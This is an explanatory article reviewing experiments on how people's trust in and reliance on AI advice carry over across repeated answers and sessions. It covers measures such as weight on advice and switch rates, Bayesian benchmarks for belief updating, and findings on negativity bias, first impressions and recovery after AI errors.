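# How trust in AI advice carries over from one use to the next

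## What are trust and reliance, and how are they measured over repeated use?

Research on trust in AI advice studies when people follow a computer system's recommendations and when they set them aside. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) dates the field's expansion to the 1980s, and the early work dealt mainly with military, aviation, banking and manufacturing systems. People have relied on automated systems both too much and too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. It also describes paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit.

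People rarely consult a system only once. For example, a learner driver might practise true-or-false questions for the theory test with an AI assistant. For each question, she picks an answer, asks the assistant, enters a final answer and then sees the correct one. On the first question, she switches from her wrong answer to the assistant's right one. On the second, they agree and are both right. On the third, she gives up her right answer for the assistant's wrong one. On the fourth, she is now wary and keeps her wrong answer, though the assistant's is right.

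By the time she reaches the fifth question, the assistant has a track record with her of three correct answers out of four. Her level of trust in it at that point is her prior trust, and her pattern of following or ignoring it is her prior reliance. Carry-over is the part of that trust or reliance that persists into the fifth question, or into next week's session.

### Trust, belief and reliance

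Trust, as Lee and See define it, is an attitude. The user expects the system to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour. A user relies on a system by acting on its advice or handing it the decision, whether or not they say they trust it. A belief about the system's accuracy is distinct from both. A learner may believe that an assistant gets three questions in four right, and accept those odds when practising but not when the answer counts towards her licence.

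Lee and See arrange these concepts in a sequence taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

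Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option available. Conversely, a driver who has trusted the same route planner for years may ignore it on the morning when a fallen tree blocks the road it recommends. Over repeated use, a change in one is therefore poor evidence of a change in the other. For example, a learner's opinion of an AI assistant may drop after the third question while she goes on accepting its answers because checking them is tedious.

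Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They separately define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user who gives 72 points out of 100 to an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and 70 points to one that is right 60% of the time, has poor resolution because their trust barely differs despite the large difference in capability.

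### Where prior trust comes from

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir divided trust into three layers, and later researchers have often adopted their division. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automated systems. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats it as a stable trait that exists before any contact with the system and varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment, which in a self-driving car include the manoeuvre, the weather, the state of the road and how confident the driver feels. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system itself. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir split it into initial learned trust, which a person holds before interacting with the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during the interaction.

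The learner's prior trust at the fifth question draws on all of these. She came with a general attitude to machines and perhaps a friend's recommendation of this assistant. Her experience with the first four questions has since raised or lowered her trust, and her mood today also affects it. Only the effect of those four questions is carry-over from her own use, so high prior trust alone does not show that experience produced it. The dynamic learned trust she builds in today's session becomes part of her initial learned trust tomorrow.

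Prior reliance is not a layer in this division because it is something the user did rather than something the user thinks. *More Than a Feeling*, an article on human-robot interaction, links it to trust through a loop taken from Lee and See. Trust influences how people act towards the automation, and the automation's attributes and actions then change their trust.

### The judge-advisor experiment

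Most of the controlled evidence comes from a design called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", gives a first answer, receives advice from an "advisor", and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be another person, a group or an algorithm. Psychologists developed the procedure to study human advice, and its use in AI studies surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

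*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports a version with many repetitions. Its 89 participants looked at a display of orange and blue pixels and used a slider to estimate the proportion of each colour. A machine's recommendation then appeared on a second scale, and participants responded again. Finally, the screen showed the true proportion and the size of the error in each response and in the recommendation. Over many trials, participants could form a view of their own skill and the machine's.

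Not all studies include that last step, ground-truth feedback. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, withheld it until the end so that the correct answers would not influence trust along the way. Their participants judged whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong in four cases. Participants in such a study still receive advice repeatedly, but they cannot check it against the correct answers as they go.

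Schemmer and colleagues argue that without a first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a participant accepted correct advice or would have given the same answer alone. But asking for a first answer may also change participants' behaviour. Spillner and colleagues had about half of their participants commit to a first answer and showed the rest the AI's suggestion immediately. Those who had committed accepted wrong advice more often, although an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite. In everyday use, few people write down an answer before they ask an AI, so the standard experiment may give a wrong estimate of how much they rely on it.

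### Measures of reliance

For numerical answers the usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the user moves:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a person first estimates 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. Staying at 40 gives 0 and adopting 60 gives 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. People moved 32% of the way towards advisors whose description suggested poor advice, 37% towards neutrally described ones and 48% towards those who sounded expert. Moving halfway would usually serve people better when the advice is honest and independent of their own estimate, because the average of two such estimates tends to be more accurate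 than either. These percentages are little help in understanding carry-over, because experimenters in this tradition mostly describe an advisor's quality to participants instead of letting them discover it from a track record.

The weight is negative when a person moves away from the advice and above 1 when they overshoot it. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* follows a common practice and resets every value above 1 to 1. When the first estimate equals the advice, the ratio's denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds that the weight can be unstable when the two are close. For example, with a first estimate of 59 and advice of 60, a final estimate of 61 gives a weight of 2. This could especially distort a long series, because a user who learns the task from the advice will make first estimates closer to it over time, which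 makes the later weights noisier.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a normalised alternative, which divides the distance the user moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. It stays between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the move. Someone who starts at 59, is advised 60 and moves away to 57 scores 0.4, as though they had partly followed the advice.

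An average weight can also be misleading. Love and colleagues point out that a participant who ignores the advice on 70% of trials and adopts it fully on the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever compromising. Earlier work by Soll and Larrick had found clusters of this kind at 0, 0.5 and 1. In the pixel task, most participants did average their own estimates with the advice, but a rise in the mean weight from one session to the next could still come from larger adjustments or from more frequent full adoption. Researchers need the full distribution of weights to distinguish between the two.

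When the answers are categories, researchers use the switch rate, which is how often a user who first disagreed with the advice changes to it. The learner disagreed on questions one, three and four and switched on two of them, so her switch rate is two thirds. Her agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice, is three quarters. It includes the second question, on which she already agreed with the advice, so it could not change her mind. Researchers also measure delegation, in which the user hands over the decision itself. In a forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, for instance, participants chose between an algorithm's forecast and their own.

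None of these rates takes into account whether the advice was right. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as the learner did on question three, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, as she did on question four. Both labels describe outcomes, so either can apply to a user who made no avoidable mistake. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a system's errors are random, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate than the user and never follow it if it is less accurate. Judging each case separately helps only when the errors have a pattern people can recognise.

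Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, and their scores correlate only weakly with behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found that reported trust correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it explained only about 6% of the variation in each. The two rates correlated at 0.70 with each other. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about university studies reported more trust in the system but did not rely on it more. Finding that trust lasts therefore does not show that reliance lasts, so a study needs to measure both.

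### Measuring more than once

Spillner and colleagues asked about trust once, after the last decision, as is common. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this a snapshot. They illustrate its weakness with two systems that people trust equally at the moment of measurement, although that trust developed differently. If the learner rates the assistant at 60 out of 100 after the fifth question, she may have climbed from 40, fallen from 90, or started at 60 and learned nothing about the assistant. Carry-over relates an earlier state to a later one, so a single score at the end can't measure it.

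Yang and colleagues therefore measured trust after every trial. Their 75 participants studied a set of pictures and then completed 40 recognition trials. In each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Subtracting each rating from the next gives 39 changes per person. Researchers can match each change to the event that preceded it and use the changes to test models of how people update their trust. A survey before the first trial recorded each person's general propensity to trust automation, so researchers can at least partly separate dispositional trust from the effect of the trials. Because the first rating came after the first trial, the ratings don't show how the first piece of advice changed trust.

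Measuring whether trust persists after a break requires more than one session. In an early experiment that Yang and colleagues summarise, Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust after each trial, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Researchers can use such data to compare the last rating of one day with the first of the next. A correlation between sessions still does not prove carry-over, because a person with a trusting disposition will score high on both days whatever happened in between.

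Frequent ratings may be a problem because they keep reminding participants to think about trust. Li and colleagues describe an alternative from studies of automated driving, in which researchers continuously recorded skin response, heart rate and eye movements and used machine learning to estimate trust from them.

### Disagreements over the measures

Researchers still have no agreed standard for measuring whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured this objectively and found three competing schemes for classifying the same behaviour. Ten studies compared the final answer with the advice and the truth, which the review calls the traditional view. Another ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases where the first answer and the advice differ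 in correctness. Two used the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The table applies the schemes to the learner's four answers and to one further case.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
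| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

The last row matters most in practice. Under the traditional view, a user who would have been wrong anyway counts as over-reliant, while Schemmer and colleagues leave this case out because the advice may have changed nothing. On hard tasks, where people and systems are often both wrong, the traditional count can be much higher than theirs for this reason alone.

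Even studies that share a term may calculate it differently. Spillner and colleagues divide the wrong advice that people accepted by all the wrong advice they received, which gives the learner an over-reliance rate of 100%, one case out of one. Raees and Papangelis count the correct first answers that people abandoned for wrong advice and divide by all the cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice, which gives her 33%. The second figure can fall over a series of sessions because the system makes fewer errors, even if the user responds to errors in the same way, so a comparison of early and late reliance depends on which denominator is used.

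Raees and Papangelis also found that most studies measure isolated interactions, and few track how reliance develops. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise. Nearly all the tasks had a fixed correct answer, which every measure of over- and under-reliance requires. Much of what generative AI produces, such as a draft letter or a travel plan, has no such answer, and researchers have barely begun to work out how to measure appropriate reliance on it.

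## How does trust change after each right or wrong answer?

When people rate their trust in a system after every answer, the ratings tend to follow three patterns, which Yang and colleagues call continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation. Continuity, the shortest-term form of carry-over, means that trust now is similar to trust a moment ago. For example, a learner driver who rates her trust in an assistant at 60 after one question starts the next at about 60, whatever she thought of it at the outset. Negativity bias means that a failure lowers trust by more than a success raises it. Stabilisation means that an average user's trust settles over repeated use of the same system.

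### Changes from one answer to the next

Early evidence for the asymmetry came from experiments in which the automation rarely failed. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply after each of the two faults. Failures that rare might lower trust mainly because they are surprising. Failures were common in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment, where an aid that was right 70% of the time failed in 12 of 40 trials. The table gives the average change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, for each combination that occurred often enough to analyse.

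| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | +1.2 |
| wrong | right | right | +1.9 |
| wrong | right | wrong | +1.6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | −4.2 |
| right | wrong | right | −3.7 |
| right | wrong | wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice still lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it, but the size of the change also depended on what the participant had done. Trust fell 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and 3.7 when they kept their answer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Right advice raised trust more among participants who had first been wrong than among those who had been right all along. Two users can therefore see the same track record from an assistant and end up with different levels of trust. The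 learner driver gave up a right answer on her third question, and by these averages her trust would have fallen less if she had ignored the advice.

The aid's overall reliability did not significantly affect how much trust changed after each answer, but it did affect where trust ended. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Trust ended lower for the less reliable aids because they failed more often. If a success adds about 1.5 points and a failure removes about 4.5, trust holds steady only when the aid gets three answers right for every one it gets wrong. People's general propensity to trust automation did not predict the size of the changes either, but those with a higher propensity finished with higher trust, presumably because they began with more.

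Most experiments of this kind used simple tasks and lay participants. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) looked for all three regularities in 50 licensed pharmacists. The pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference images and decided whether each vial held the right drug. An image-recognition model assisted them in two blocks of 100 trials. After each trial, they learned whether they and the model had been right and rated their trust.

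Each trust rating correlated strongly with the one just before it and more weakly with earlier ones. The average change was 2.98 points after a correct prediction and 15.80 after an incorrect one. These changes shrank by about 0.4 points with each further error and 0.04 with each further success. Trust fell most, by about 18 points, when a pharmacist had rightly accepted a drug and the model interrupted with a false objection. It fell by about 11 points when the pharmacist had wrongly rejected a drug and the model agreed, although that figure comes from few cases.

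Kim and colleagues picked images that the model often got wrong, which lowered its accuracy from 98.5% to 79%. At 98.5% accuracy, a pharmacist would see an error about once in 67 prescriptions. Errors that rare could affect trust differently, perhaps more strongly because pharmacists wouldn't expect them.

### A Bayesian benchmark

None of these figures shows whether people change their trust by too much or too little. To judge that, researchers compare people with a learner who follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual version is the Beta-Bernoulli model:

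belief = (S·p + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p is the user's initial belief that the system will answer correctly, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong answers seen since then. S is the strength of the initial belief, measured in imaginary past answers. A user with p = 0.7 and S = 10 reacts as though she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right.

One failure lowers her belief to 7/11, or about 0.64. One success would have raised it to 8/11, or about 0.73. If she sees ten answers, three right and seven wrong, her belief falls to (7 + 3)/(10 + 10) = 0.50. A person who updates at half the Bayesian rate would move only half as far, from 0.70 to about 0.60. This is called conservative updating, which means the belief changes in the right direction but by less than Bayes' rule prescribes.

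A small reaction to an error can be rational, because the right reaction depends on S, the strength of the user's prior trust. A single failure lowers belief from 0.70 to 0.47 when S = 2, but only to 0.69 when S = 50. Two users who both start at 0.70 can therefore respond very differently to the same error without either being irrational.

A learner who follows this formula shows all three regularities. Trust is continuous because each new belief starts from the last one. It stabilises because each further answer is a smaller share of the evidence. At a belief of 0.70, a failure lowers belief by 6.4 percentage points when the total of imaginary and real answers so far is 10, and by 0.7 points when it is 100. Trust is also asymmetric, because a right answer changes belief little when the learner already expects it. If b is the current belief and N the total so far, a success raises belief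 by (1 − b)/(N + 1) and a failure lowers it by b/(N + 1). A failure therefore has b/(1 − b) times the effect of a success, which is 2.3 times at a belief of 0.7 and nine times at 0.9.

So a larger reaction to failures does not by itself show a bias. In the picture-recognition experiment, trust at the end averaged about 71 across the three groups. If that score is treated as a probability, the formula predicts a reaction to failures 2.4 times as large as the reaction to successes. The observed ratios were about 2.6 and 3.1 in comparisons of trials that differed only in whether the advice was right, so most of the asymmetry can be explained without a bias.

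Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a better test because their version of the model has separate weights for successes and failures. They fitted it to data from 39 people who rated their trust over 100 trials while four simulated drones searched for threats. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes, which points to a negativity bias beyond the asymmetry that Bayes' rule produces.

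Unequal weights also affect where trust settles. If r is the system's reliability, w_s the weight on successes and w_f the weight on failures, trust in this model approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

Guo and Yang give an illustration in which each right answer has a weight of 20 and each wrong answer a weight of 50. With these weights, trust in a system that is right 80% of the time settles at 16/26, or about 0.62. The user will look stable and experienced but will permanently underrate the system, so stable trust is not evidence that the trust matches the system's accuracy.

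The model's typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models, although it received a new rating from the participant every ten trials. The model did not fit everyone, and the three regularities describe only an average user. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four of the 39 participants reported almost no trust whatever the drones did.

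### Stated beliefs and delegation

Trust ratings are awkward to compare with Bayes' rule because a trust score of 70 has no exact meaning, unlike a stated belief that an AI has a 70% chance of being right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) collected such beliefs from 240 US adults over 7,200 trials in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Each participant did ten trials on each of three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that 30% were right on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and varied the order of the tasks.

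On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Finally, they said how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability.

To apply the formula, the researchers needed a value of S for each person. Before each task, they asked participants for their current belief, what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. The gap between the last two beliefs equals 1/(S + 1). If someone says 73% and 64%, the gap is nine percentage points, so S is about 10. The benchmark therefore depends partly on the strength of belief implied by each person's own answers.

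Biswas and colleagues then regressed the actual changes in belief on the changes the formula prescribed. A slope of 1 would mean full Bayesian updating, and a slope of 0 would mean no response to the evidence. After feedback, participants changed their beliefs about half as much as the formula prescribed. The slope was 0.52 among those whose hypothetical answers passed the strictest checks. It was between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules, including versions that assigned an S of 5, 10 or 20 to people whose answers were unusable.

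Stated beliefs also predicted delegation. The odds of delegating were about a fifth higher for every ten more points of belief in the AI, with self-confidence held constant, and about a seventh lower for every ten more points of self-confidence, with belief in the AI held constant. Belief in the AI predicted delegation most strongly on grammar questions and least strongly on picture questions, where people delegated more often anyway. The experimenters did not assign beliefs at random, so some participants may have delegated for other reasons and stated beliefs to match.

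Slow updating can therefore affect how much a user relies on an assistant. The user who started at 0.70 saw an assistant get three out of ten grammar questions right. At half speed she now believes 0.60 instead of 0.50, and her odds of handing over the next question are about a fifth higher than if she had updated fully. The assistant's real accuracy is 0.30, so even a Bayesian learner, who updates fully, is too optimistic after ten answers.

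Participants' initial belief was about eight points higher for each additional point they scored on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation. They also carried over part of their belief from the previous task, even though the AI's accuracy had been different in that task.

### Reports that did not move

The average slope of one half combines many reports that did not change with a minority that moved about as far as the formula prescribed. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the stated belief did not change at all after 67.3% of the trials, and changed by less than five points after 76.4%. Among the reports that did move, the slope was 0.949, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.08.

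The term "belief update gate" refers to this division between whether a report changes and how far it changes. A report was more likely to change when the outcome was far from what the participant had expected, as when someone at 90% sees a failure. Among reports that changed, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected predicted the direction and size of the change. From the same starting belief, these reports ended about 19 points higher after a right answer than after a wrong one.

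The figure of 0.949 comes from trials selected by their result, so it does not show that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they pay attention. Suppose six answers in a row each call for a drop of four points. A user lowers her belief by four points after three of them and leaves the slider alone after the others. Every change she makes matches the formula exactly, but her belief has dropped 12 points instead of 24. Ignoring evidence half the time departs from Bayes' rule, and excluding the trials where she ignored it hides that departure.

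A slope near 1 is also an average over people and trials, and it can result from overreactions and underreactions that cancel out. Biswas and colleagues compared 13 models of how belief might develop over a participant's ten trials on a task. Of the 656 sequences they could classify, the plain Bayesian model fitted best for six, and a model in which belief never changes fitted best for 233. Neither model has adjustable parameters, so a complexity penalty does not explain the difference. However, ten trials are too few to tell reliably which model an individual follows. When the researchers simulated data from the no-change model, their method identified it only 60% of the time.

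The unmoved reports are harder to interpret. Some users may have learned from an answer without changing their report. For a user with a belief of 0.90 and an S of 10, a right answer should raise the belief by less than one point, and few people would bother to enter that on a slider. Fatigue could also contribute, since users changed their reports in about 37% of cases in the first three trials of a task and about 30% later on. A model that combined weaker updating with rounded reports could reproduce the share of unmoved reports almost exactly.

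Rounding does not explain everything, though. Some participants never moved the slider in all 30 trials, although they saw outcomes just as surprising as the others did. Both groups began about 30 points away from the AI's true accuracy. By the end of a task, the others had reduced the gap to 21 points, while those who never moved the slider were still 30 points away and gave no sign of any improvement in their private beliefs.

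### Expectations about the source

The link between surprise and changes in trust fits a finding by Cooper and colleagues (2025) in *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*. Online participants tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, and received AI advice either while deciding or after making a first evaluation. The advice improved detection regardless of its timing. Computational modelling indicated that participants' willingness to agree with the AI depended on a changing level of trust, which they adjusted according to how well they expected the AI to perform. On this account, the same error should reduce trust more in a system that people expect to be excellent than in one they already consider mediocre. The evidence is indirect because it comes from a model fitted to people's decisions.

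People can also have expectations about the kind of source that gives the answers. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 900 people, who each saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes (successes or failures). One group was told that the sequences were stock-market predictions by an AI model, another that they came from human forecasters, and a third that they came from dice. The sequences were the same for every group. After each sequence, participants decided whether to "count on" the next outcome being a success.

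The researchers measured the effect of the success rate by comparing each sequence with one in which the successes and failures were swapped, such as six successes and two failures against two successes and six failures. Participants gave past success the most weight when they thought the source was human, less when they thought it was AI, and the least when they thought it was dice. How much a record of right answers persuades people therefore depends on whether they think skill produced it.

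Measuring the effect of streaks required comparing sequences with the same outcomes in opposite orders. For example, one sequence might begin with four successes in a row and the other end with them. The Beta-Bernoulli formula uses only the totals, so with p = 0.7 and S = 10, six successes and two failures give a belief of 0.72 in either order. But when participants thought they were looking at dice, they expected streaks to reverse, an error known as the gambler's fallacy. They reacted less strongly to streaks from AI and from people, and the experiment detected no difference between the two.

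In a final stage, participants received good or bad feedback on their own decisions and chose an AI or a human source for the last round. The effect of this feedback on their choice did not differ significantly between those who had been judging an AI and those who had been judging humans. The experiment therefore offers little support for the idea that people punish an AI more than a person for a series of bad results. But participants only read finished records on a screen, whereas the learner driver followed the advice and suffered from it.

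### Strong reactions to failure and slow learning

Users can react strongly to failure and still update conservatively. The asymmetry is the ratio between their reactions to wrong and right answers, whereas conservatism is about how large those reactions are compared with the benchmark. The table shows three imaginary users who all start with a belief of 70% and an S of 10.

| User | After a success | After a failure | Failure ÷ success |
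|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | +2.7 | −6.4 | 2.3 |
| Half the Bayesian rate | +1.4 | −3.2 | 2.3 |
| Conservative, with extra weight on failures | +0.7 | −4.5 | 6.4 |

The last user reacts more than six times as strongly to a failure as to a success, but too weakly to both. The reanalysis offers hints that such people exist. When the surprise was equally large, people were somewhat less likely to change their reports after a right answer than after a wrong one. A model with separate learning rates for good and bad news fitted best for 26% of the sequences, more than any other model in which beliefs change. Biswas and colleagues warn that coarse reporting, or beliefs already so high that they had little room to rise, could produce the same pattern.

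But the pharmacists' ratings do not fit this account. Suppose a Bayesian learner has an S of 10 and a belief that stays near the pill-recognition model's accuracy of 79%. Over a block of 100 trials, each error would lower that belief by about two points on average, and each success would raise it by about half a point. Even with an S of 1, each error would lower it by only about three points on average. The pharmacists' trust changed by almost 16 points after an error and by three after a success. If their ratings were beliefs about accuracy, they overreacted to both. Ratings in the picture-recognition experiment also changed more than the Bayesian learner's belief would, but the difference was much smaller.

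The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of question measure different things. A trust rating just after an error may partly reflect the pharmacist's irritation at being wrongly contradicted, which can pass without changing their view of the model's accuracy. The studies also differ in their participants, tasks and stakes, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Biswas and colleagues asked for both trust ratings and beliefs after every trial, so their data could show whether a person's trust falls sharply while their belief barely changes.

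Kim and colleagues did not test whether a drop in trust changed how much pharmacists relied on the AI for the next prescription.

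## Do first impressions last, and does trust recover after errors?

Every user has some level of trust in a system before its first answer. Part of it is dispositional trust, which raised participants' initial belief in the AI in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Some of it may be undeserved, since *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who get no feedback can find an adviser that has always been wrong as persuasive as one that has always been right.

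*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) examined how long people's general tendency to trust automation continues to affect their trust in a particular AI. The 300 participants saw pictures of shapes or animals and judged whether a simulated AI had named them correctly. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. After the first ten trials, each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust automation was associated with about two thirds of a point more trust in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

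Propensity to trust did not predict trust after the second phase once the researchers took trust after the first into account. Propensity may still have mattered, because the first rating already reflects it. A trusting person who starts high and stays high would produce the same result. After the third phase, propensity predicted trust again among those who had judged animals, but not among those who had judged shapes.

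### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Older findings conflicted on whether people start out for or against algorithms. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors avoided it more readily than a human forecaster who had made the same errors, even when the algorithm was more accurate. This became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labelled as a person's. Their tasks ranged from visual estimates to geopolitical forecasts.

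People may prefer algorithms until they see them fail, which would reconcile the two findings. Han and Ko (2025) argue for this account in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*. They link it to the "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines should make no mistakes, which would make any mistake especially damaging. In their first experiment, 189 South Korean adults who had invested in funds read identical recommendations from either a human expert or an AI adviser. Trust averaged 4.79 out of 7 for the AI and 4.44 for the human, which fits algorithm appreciation.

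Their second experiment had three rounds, and two thirds of the groups saw the adviser make an error in the second. The AI's advantage did not change significantly over the three rounds, though it should have shrunk after the second if people punished the AI more harshly than a person. Herold and colleagues had also found little evidence that people react more strongly to an AI's bad results than to a person's. These data therefore support an initial preference for AI better than they support a special aversion to it after errors.

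### A good or bad first session

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a first impression survives from one session to the next. Its 201 participants searched for housing in three sessions, two days apart. Each session had two scenarios, such as a doctoral student who wants a studio near a supermarket for at least two years and can pay up to €750. Only one of the 12 houses on the website met all the requirements, and finding it earned a bonus of 25 pence.

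Participants could search by hand or press a button to ask an AI system for a suggestion. They could then submit the suggested house straight away or check its details first. The system suggested the right house both times in a good session and a wrong one both times in a bad session. The researchers assigned about 25 people to each of the eight possible orders of good and bad sessions. Participants rated their trust on a 12-item scale at the end of each session. The researchers left the 26 people who never used the system out of the trust analysis.

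Average trust over the three sessions was significantly higher for the order good-bad-bad than for bad-bad-good. Of the orders with one good session, only good-bad-bad produced significantly higher average trust than three bad sessions. Its average also did not differ significantly from that of bad-good-good, which had two good sessions. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. But among the orders with two good sessions, average trust did not differ significantly according to when the bad session came. Three good sessions produced higher average trust than any of those orders.

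Average trust over three sessions is a poor test of whether a first impression lasts, because any carry-over between sessions raises the average when the good session comes first. Suppose a user weighs every session equally, so that her trust always equals the percentage of good sessions so far. If only the first session is good, her ratings are 100, 50 and 33, which average 61. If only the last is good, they are 0, 0 and 33, which average 11. Her trust ends at 33 in both cases.

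Changes from session to session within each order show more clearly that trust can recover. Trust fell significantly when a bad session followed a good one. When two good sessions followed a bad one, trust rose significantly in the second session and, contrary to the researchers' expectation, again in the third. The researchers suggest that participants may have thought the system was learning. Trust also tended to fall further in a second bad session, but these declines were not significant.

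Participants' behaviour at the start of the third session is informative because they had not yet seen that session's advice. The table pools the published rates for participants who had the same first two sessions.

| First two sessions | Asked the system at the start of session 1 | Asked the system at the start of session 3 |
|---|---|---|
| good, good | 73% | 75% |
| bad, good | 69% | 65% |
| good, bad | 70% | 58% |
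| bad, bad | 63% | 48% |

Two bad sessions lowered use, but about half of the participants still asked for advice. Use was no higher after a good session followed by a bad one than after the reverse order. If anything, the more recent session had the larger effect, but with about 50 people in each row, a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance. Even the two groups in the last row differed widely, at 33% and 63%, although their experience up to then had been the same.

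Past experience with the system mattered less once people had opened a suggestion, because they could check it. On average, they submitted 62% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones. In the group with two bad sessions and then a good one, about 70% of those who opened a suggestion in the last session submitted it, compared with 84% to 89% in the group that had seen only good sessions. That group had submitted only 35% on the first search, so a good record still made people more willing to accept the system's suggestions.

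### Early and late errors

Experiments on the timing of errors within a single session appear to contradict each other. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Their stated trust fell after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Their reliance on the advice fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that a run of good advice builds trust and makes people more tolerant of an occasional error.

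*When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports a larger difference. In its two experiments, a substantial early error caused a considerable and lasting drop in reliance, while a late one caused a smaller, temporary drop. The timing of the error made no significant difference when users had more control over how to use the predictions. One possible explanation is that users who can adjust an algorithm's predictions have less reason to abandon the algorithm altogether.

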